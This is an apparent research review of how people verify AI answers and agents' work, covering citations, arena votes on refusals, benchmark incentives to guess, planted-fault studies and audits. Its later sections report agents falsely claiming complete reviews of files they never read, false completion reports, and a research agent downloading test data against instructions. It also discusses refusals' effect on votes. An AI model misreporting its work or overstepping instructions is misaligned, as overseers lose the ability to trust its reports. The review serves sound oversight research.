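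Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched ChatGPT's answer, so these pages were not the source of the answer.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers more when the citations were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but voters on live chat sites tend to prefer answers with more citations.

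Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and the researchers counted this as a check. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Trust was lower in the answers they checked than in the others, but this doesn't show that checking reduced trust, because people may have checked answers they already doubted.

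When people checked a random citation, its advantage seems to have disappeared. They rated their trust in these answers at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that an irrelevant citation raises trust only until someone checks it, but the same problem of prior doubt applies.

The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show directly whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people rarely look at citations, and random ones raise trust too, so citations probably mainly raise trust in answers generally, whether right or wrong.

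#### How often people look at the sources

Participants in the medical experiment clicked links more often, as one might expect when the questions were hard and they had been asked to find the correct answer. They opened at least one link for 31% to 35% of the questions, depending on the group, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. This gap between what participants said and what they did is also a reason to be cautious about the three-quarters of survey respondents who said they check AI output.

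In real conversations, AI answers often give users no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The conversations came from two collections that people had shared publicly or agreed to share. About 32% of the AI's answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The researchers' software probably counted some mentions of authority by mistake, and some links may have been lost when people exported their conversations. After a correction for the false matches, mentions of authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

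These records show what users wrote next, but not whether they clicked a link. A language model sorted the replies into those that accepted the answer, asked for support for it ("checking") or disputed it ("challenging"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin then compared how often each kind of reply followed answers with different features, adjusting for topic, answer length and system. When an answer contained a web address, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.86 times as high as when it did not, and the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high. Links therefore did not simply reassure people, although users may also get more links when they ask about disputed subjects.

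Expressions of uncertainty had much weaker associations, with checks rising by 10% and challenges by 4% relative to acceptances. In conversations about technical problems, however, challenges fell by 14% while checks rose by 8%, so users seem to have treated uncertainty as a reason to ask more questions. Refusals drew the strongest reaction. When people were looking for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.9 times as high after a refusal, and the ratio of checks to acceptances 1.8 times as high.

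The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, so these figures can't show whether users challenged the incorrect ones. A user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and carried on would also count as having simply accepted the answer.

### Evidence for people who are looking for errors

People who have been told to look for errors should benefit most from sources. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. People who got a generated explanation trusted the system more than people who had the full article, but caught fewer errors. Another group received three relevant passages. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how each kind of help affected right and wrong answers.

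| Help available | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| Generated explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 seconds |

Compared with the full article, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 7 percentage points and of wrong answers by 33. These increases are not directly comparable, because acceptance of right answers was already 91% with the article and had little room to rise. A standard measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, d′, adjusts for this by converting both acceptance rates to a normal-distribution scale before subtracting one from the other. It was about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. Most of the difference between the groups was therefore a general shift in how readily people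 accepted answers, which is consistent with their similar overall accuracy.

The effect of this shift on users' accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 10% of the time, the explanation group would judge 92% of its answers correctly and the article group 89%. With a system that was wrong half the time, the figures would be 69% and 82%. A company testing a fairly accurate product could conclude that explanations help, even though users given explanations would miss about six in ten of its errors.

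Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes identified wrong answers as wrong. The result therefore applies to one-sided arguments that people mistook for independent checks. It might not apply to explanations that present the case for and against an answer.

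For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of help, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. An agent's account of a long job is more like a summary than a simple fact, so short supporting material may be least adequate for long jobs, which is where users most want it.

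*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, found that evidence without a verdict helped people judge claims on which the AI's confidence was low. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own judgement was correct. When it was incorrect, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Other forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, and did not improve accuracy overall. An agent could similarly show the changed lines and the test output, and let the user decide whether the work is finished.

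## Votes on live chat answers, and what they teach models

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the questions and controlled the answers. On public comparison sites, people ask their own questions and vote on the replies. Developers can train models on these votes, so what voters dislike may affect how often later models refuse, warn or guess.

### How an arena works

On Chatbot Arena, a widely used comparison site, a user types a question and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

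chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance. Voters tend to favour long answers, so LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added differences in length, headings and lists to the calculation. A model then gets less credit for wins that its style explains.

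### How refusals fare

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user asked a single question. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly labelled 88% of responses it had not been trained on. Pasch's "ethical" refusals cite safety, law or morality, so they are policy refusals. "Technical" refusals cite a lack of information or ability. They include abstentions, but also replies that the model has no access to, for example, today's gold price. Disclaimers mention a limit but still attempt the task.

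| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

In all but the last column, answers with ethical disclaimers seem to do as well as ordinary ones, probably because they were often compared with refusals. Warnings therefore lose votes too, but far fewer than refusals do.

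Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem to judge the user. That may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different kinds of request. A voter who asks for a rude joke gets what they wanted if the other model writes it, whereas a voter who asks for the gold price may get little of value from the other model's answer if neither model can look the price up. Pasch did not check whether the winning answers were true, so some technical refusals may have lost to an invented price.

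Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, perhaps because longer refusals more often gave reasons or alternatives. Length made no clear difference to the win rate of technical refusals.

How well refusals did in the votes also depended on the prompt. OpenAI's moderation software left 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals unflagged. These unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. They also tied more often on flagged prompts, which could mean that voters found the refusal reasonable or that both models had refused.

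#### What people do after a refusal

A refusal can lose a vote without driving the user away. In ordinary chat, where users see only one answer, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people continued after a refusal. Because the same model may refuse or grant a request partly by chance, Kireyev compared conversations that began with very similar risky prompts. Of 13 estimates precise enough to use, seven showed that a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

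A simple comparison would have overstated how much refusals drive users away. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts often leave early anyway. Continuing doesn't necessarily mean a user is satisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

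### Votes for citations

Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in votes on models that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025 and tested which features of an answer were associated with winning.

Voters preferred answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.21, meaning an answer one step ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of otherwise even contests. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model read each cited page and judge whether it supported the claim attached to it. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) about as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

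These correlations may partly reflect voters' preference for answers with more content. The researchers counted pairs of claims and citations, so an answer with more irrelevant citations also made more claims. But the votes show no sign that people penalised irrelevant citations.

### What a vote leaves out

Arena voters choose what to ask, so the results reflect the interests of people who visit these sites, including people testing what a model will refuse. Voters don't have to check an answer before voting, and many have nothing at stake in it. If they act on a false answer and regret it later, the site has already recorded their preference.

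When three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But voters can penalise an answer for being false only if they notice that it is.

### From votes to training

Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their votes to train reward models. Developers would store each vote as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They would then adjust the reward model until it usually scored the preferred answer higher. This step often uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer instead of each model. Finally, the chatbot would write many answers, the reward model would score them, and training would make the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored high.

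Pasch's figures give a rough estimate of the scores a reward model would learn. Under the formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of losses to wins. Leaving out ties, technical refusals would score about 1.06 points below their typical opponent (ln(46/16)), and ethical refusals about 1.85 points below (ln(51/8)).

Suppose, then, that an ordinary answer scores 0, an abstention scores −1.06, and an answer that voters recognise as wrong scores −3 because it loses 20 times for every win. Suppose also that the chatbot has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and that voters notice a quarter of wrong answers, about the share of subtle falsehoods that people spotted without a warning in the experiment on disclaimers. A guess then scores an average of 0.9 × 0.25 × −3, or about −0.68. This is higher than the score for abstaining, so training would favour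 guessing even though the guess is nine times as likely to be wrong as right.

Voters would have to notice about 40% of the errors for abstaining to score better than answering. If the chatbot had an even chance of being right, they would have to notice about 70%. The same pressure could affect agents if people voted on their reports, since "I updated all fifteen files" sounds better than admitting that one is missing.

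This is a prediction, because neither Pasch nor Miroyan and colleagues trained a model on the votes they studied. Developers can also add other rewards, such as the reward for accurate confidence that Damani and colleagues tested. And reward models' scores don't always match users' preferences. Several of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave low scores to the vague partial answers that people liked.

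Using AI judges instead of voters may help with ethical refusals but not technical ones. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than human voters did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A model trained on AI judgements might therefore still learn not to admit ignorance.

Votes can also shape models without being used in training, because developers test unreleased versions on the site and can release the one voters like best. Arena, the company that now runs the site, argues that this barely distorts the rankings, adding around 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. But even if the rankings are fair, a developer that releases the favourite selects for whatever won the votes, including a willingness to guess.

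### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Guessing can also raise a model's score on tests with an answer key. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students taking an exam that gives zero for both blank and wrong answers. A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten influential tests the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a scale on which such a reply could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

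Developers use test scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so the scoring can influence how models behave even if no model trains on the test. The proposed remedy is the stated penalty from the theory section. If the model should abstain when its confidence is below t, each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 3 points for a threshold of 75%.

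Results from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how much the penalty matters. The researchers put 4,326 factual questions to two OpenAI models from 2025. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. The table gives the models' scores per 100 questions.

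| Penalty per wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

Without a penalty for errors, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.09 points would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both score lower than a model that declines every question, although neither had information about the penalty when it answered.

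GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy also came from declining questions, not from being less able to answer them. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, using four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors for all four but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every error penalty tested.

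But stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Developers can also resist the incentive to favor guessing, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on this test's usual measure.

### Refusals and false answers in deployed chatbots

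If chatbots have become more willing to guess, they should decline fewer questions and give more false answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audits chatbots by giving them prompts based on false claims in the news and recording whether each chatbot corrects the claim, repeats it or gives no real answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit. The August figures for corrected claims are calculated from the other two columns.

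| Audit of ten chatbots | No answer | Repeated the false claim | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and correct answers by 14. If the questions were comparable, the chatbots were right about 45% of the time on those they would previously have declined. In the illustration of the answering threshold, that accuracy justifies answering if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (a threshold of 25%), but not if it does four times as much harm (a threshold of 70%).

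The choice of starting month makes a large difference. Measured from the first audit, false answers rose by 5 points and corrections by 24, so more than 80% of the extra answers would be correct. The first audit covered only 300 responses, and the claims change with the news, so a few difficult claims could shift the results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that some prompts imitate people who want to spread a false claim. The rates are therefore too high to describe everyday questions, and declining some of these prompts would be sensible.

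The audits can't show that votes or tests caused the change. NewsGuard attributes it to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to false reports. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had changed their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining.

False answers haven't kept rising either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. In 2025, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini declined to answer factual questions far more often than the earlier o4-mini, and made far fewer errors. But a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, often guessed. According to the website Live in the Future, it got a record 57% of answers correct on a knowledge test in April 2026, but when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining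 nearly nine times in ten.

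## Experiments on noticing that an agent's finished work is wrong

Like voters who hear a false answer, people who receive an agent's finished work can penalise an error only if they notice it. When researchers ask users how easy a failure was to notice, as Mittal and colleagues did, the answers cover only failures that people noticed or can imagine. Experimenters can instead plant faults in the work, so they know which ones each person missed.

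### A coding agent with planted faults

In the most detailed of these experiments, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and faulty in two despite passing the automatic checks. Participants could hand in only code that passed the checks, but the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

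One task was a billing program for a gym. It had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the correct total was zero, but the program gave $40. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge could not, because the program handled those correctly. Participants had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

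Such faults also occur when researchers don't plant them. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents on computer-aided design, found silent failures in 14.1% of attempts by agents that worked in a single pass.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The overall rate therefore depends as much on which faults the researchers chose as on the participants.

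Participants who missed a fault were usually confident that the program met every requirement. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained (79%). Confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the fault, averaging 4.22 in the second half of the session, compared with 3.94 for missed faults.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the fault may have made them think they had checked more carefully.

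Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the fault and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants who missed a fault would have resolved it with five more minutes. The slowest tasks were also not the most successful. The billing task took 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.7 for the timetable task. People who resolved a fault also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about it.

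More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent faults. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The gap between skill levels is a problem for anyone who uses an agent to do work beyond their own ability. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they ran the tests and accepted the code.

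### Where the checking broke down

Few participants accepted the work without looking at it, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the recordings to see how far each attempt got.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not one that could expose the fault | 5 |
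| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Exposed the fault with a relevant check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the fault by reading and editing the code | 2 |

A generic check meant rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never went beyond generic checks. When participants saw evidence of the fault, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases, so most of the difficulty was in thinking of what might be wrong. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tried it and saw the program fail. Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues liked the wording of a notice telling people to verify the results, but such a notice does not help people think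 of what might be wrong.

Asking the agent to check its own work may add little. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line and found that they already checked their work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right in about 93% of cases. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly found. A specific question, such as "Does this handle a refund equal to the charge?", at least directs the agent to a particular risk.

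After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their programs had worked. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent faults in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the fault in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and one participant began to suspect that the tasks contained traps. Every participant got the feedback, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

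That suspicion was reasonable, because the agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks. People whose agent is usually right have much less reason to look for faults and might miss more of them.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said that an obvious failure had made them start checking again. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

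The order of the tasks allowed a rough test of how long this lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. It looks as if the failure made people more alert and a single success was enough to relax them again.

But the 11 tasks came from only six people, who each worked through the same order twice. A few weaker programmers among them could have produced much of the difference. A test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was one of several exploratory comparisons. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that, but they estimated each task's difficulty from only 11 or 12 attempts.

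The numbers also don't fit the explanation very well. Participants whose silent fault came before the visible failure resolved about 39% of those faults. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then fades, participants with a correct task in between should have returned to roughly that rate and resolved about four of their 11 faults, but they resolved one. Most of the gap therefore comes from an unusually poor result among six people, and much less of it from improvement after a failure. The 39% is itself an imperfect baseline, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first half before starting the second.

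A better test would randomly vary the number of correct tasks between a failure and the next hidden fault, and would include far more people in each group.

### Plans that look reasonable

Some agents show the user a plan before they start, which should let people catch a mistake before it does damage. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise and correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

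Three of the six plans were flawed. One of them combined buying euros and selling dollars in a single step, and the agent carried out only one of the two transactions. Depending on the task, 79% to 97% of people who saw a flawed plan but could not edit it trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate.

Editing also spoiled some good plans. The agent set an alarm correctly 95% of the time with no user involvement, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not supervise the steps. Supervision clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the share of correct trips from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the results, and doing both was more mentally demanding.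 Today's agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but more capable agents also write more plausible plans, so users may find the remaining flaws harder to see.

### Showing the evidence behind an answer

Many agents also keep a record of their actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that keeps such a record. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users affected by this noticed, but none of the three got the right figure. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

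The researchers then gave 12 people three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% but took the longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed logical, much as people trusted the flawed plans.

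In a third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this with the ordinary record alone. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a different display with 14 people. The display shows working copies of the web pages the agent based its answer on, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. The ordinary display gave links to the pages and a list of steps. In both studies, half of the agents' answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

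| | Links and steps | HANSEL's pages | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Wrong answers caught | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when the user was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds | 232 seconds | 217 seconds |
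| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 | 4.17 | 4.60 |

Zhang and colleagues' test was the harder one because participants had to replace a wrong answer with the right one, not just reject it. Their checklist display saved a useful amount of time, about 40 seconds, when people correctly identified an error, but its overall effect on time was small. Neither display clearly helped people catch more errors. With so few participants, a real improvement could have gone undetected, but the checklist group caught exactly as many wrong answers as the other group.

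People were more confident with the checklist, including when they were wrong. Those who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 with the checklist and 3.64 without it. This may be partly because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, which made that account easier to read but no more accurate. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting appeared with a green tick.

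Working copies of web pages give users a better chance of finding the agent's mistakes. In one of HANSEL's tasks, the agent searched for a flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could see this on the page and correct it. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right.

Both studies probably made the ordinary displays look better than they would in daily use. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer, and many did the task again in a browser. With the ordinary display in HANSEL's experiment, people left the interface in 40 of the 42 cases they got right. Someone who has delegated a task to save time is unlikely to repeat it, so a quicker way of checking might catch more errors in practice if it leads people to check at all.

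A clearer record makes information easier to find. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and a structured display cut 74 seconds from the time they took on questions about the files the agent had produced. But they knew from the questions what to look for, and the programmers most often failed at working that out.

### Checking while the agent works

Users can also check the work as it progresses, before later steps hide an early mistake. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called Pista that pauses after each important change. It shows the formula it used and the cells affected, and the user can correct that step without starting again. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

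Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work reveals errors that a later review would miss. Some participants agreed, but the counts give the claim little support. People detected an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, and these figures include problems that the tool itself pointed out. They completed about half of the requirements either way (53% and 50%). Pista more clearly improved their understanding of the work. Their explanations of what the agent had done contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista, compared with 2.94 without it. They also trusted Pista more, and one participant said that this made them feel less need to check thoroughly.

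Checking earlier can save time even if it doesn't help people notice more errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 30-step job. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps. If the user checks after every ten steps, it has to redo only eight. If each check takes as long as two steps, the two extra checks take as long as four steps and save 20 when this mistake occurs. They therefore save time on average if a mistake like this happens in more than one job in five.

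Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a fuller model of this trade-off and used it to decide when an agent should pause. In an experiment with 48 people, these pauses reduced the time needed to finish a task and repair its errors by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. In earlier interviews, though, one person said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. The model is most useful for errors that people recognise when they look. Someone who doesn't think to test a refund will miss the fault in the billing program whether they check at step 10 or step 30.

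### Using another agent to check

Another option is to give the user a second agent that searches the first one's records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that does scientific research and saves every step. They generated a paper from its work, planted errors that misrepresented the code or the records, and gave eight reviewers up to an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the full records and an "audit agent" that could search them and rerun analyses, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

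This is a much larger improvement than any of the new displays produced, and both groups had the same time limit. Each group had only four people, so the true size of the improvement is very uncertain. The planted errors also suited the approach, because an agent can find a claim that contradicts the records by comparing the two. Reviewers might gain less when the research agent has used a poor method and described it accurately.

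The reviewers still had to judge what the audit agent told them. Of the 33 problems its users reported, 19 matched none of the planted errors. Some of these may have been real flaws, but somebody would have to investigate each one. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that the paper was right.

The auditor's accuracy also depended on having the research agent's records. In a separate test without human reviewers, Queen and colleagues altered half of 50 claims and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. On a scale where 1 means it flagged every altered claim and no others, the agent scored 0.965 with the research agent's records and 0.268 with only the report. An audit also found a problem that nobody had planted: the research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. The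 researchers returned to an earlier saved version, blocked the download and reran the later work.

People and agents may also notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents, one of which led the team. The person detected 12% of the other agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents often caught one another's mistakes, so these low shares don't mean that the person examined the remaining errors and missed them. The shares also exclude any errors that the whole team overlooked. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The agents also caught some of the person's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a measurement that was off by a factor of ten.

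## Agents' reports checked against what the agents did

Experiments with planted faults show what users miss, but not how often agents misreport their work. Audits can measure this because they can expose a false report even if the user who received it was satisfied.

### How an audit works

Agent software can log each command an agent runs, each file it opens and the results. An auditor checks the log against the claims in the agent's final report, such as a claim that the tests passed. The auditor also has to compare the log with the original request, because a report can contain only true statements and still not mention that the agent skipped part of the job.

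Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not show the state of the work when the agent made the claim. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test.

Xu and colleagues define a false completion report as one that claims completion (R = 1) when the log does not support it (E = 0). They collected examples by giving three small open models tasks that the models could not complete as instructed, such as reading a file they had no way to open. This fixed E at 0, so a person only had to read the report to decide R. The collection has 940 false completion reports among 3,210 runs, but this isn't a natural rate, because the researchers added runs of whichever kind was scarce.

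One drawback of the definition is that E is 0 whether an agent did almost all of the job or almost none of it. Measuring how much it did requires a task with countable parts.

### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues checked agents' reports against their actions in five file-review scenarios: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of a company's infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a plan for a software team's next round of work (519). The tasks were long but feasible, and the proprietary models could take in all the files at once. The prompts asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review.

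Twelve models each attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. A program counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the reports on incomplete reviews, using the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files the agent had and had not read.

Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. The table gives counts out of 100 runs for each model (40 for Gemini).

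| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
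| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

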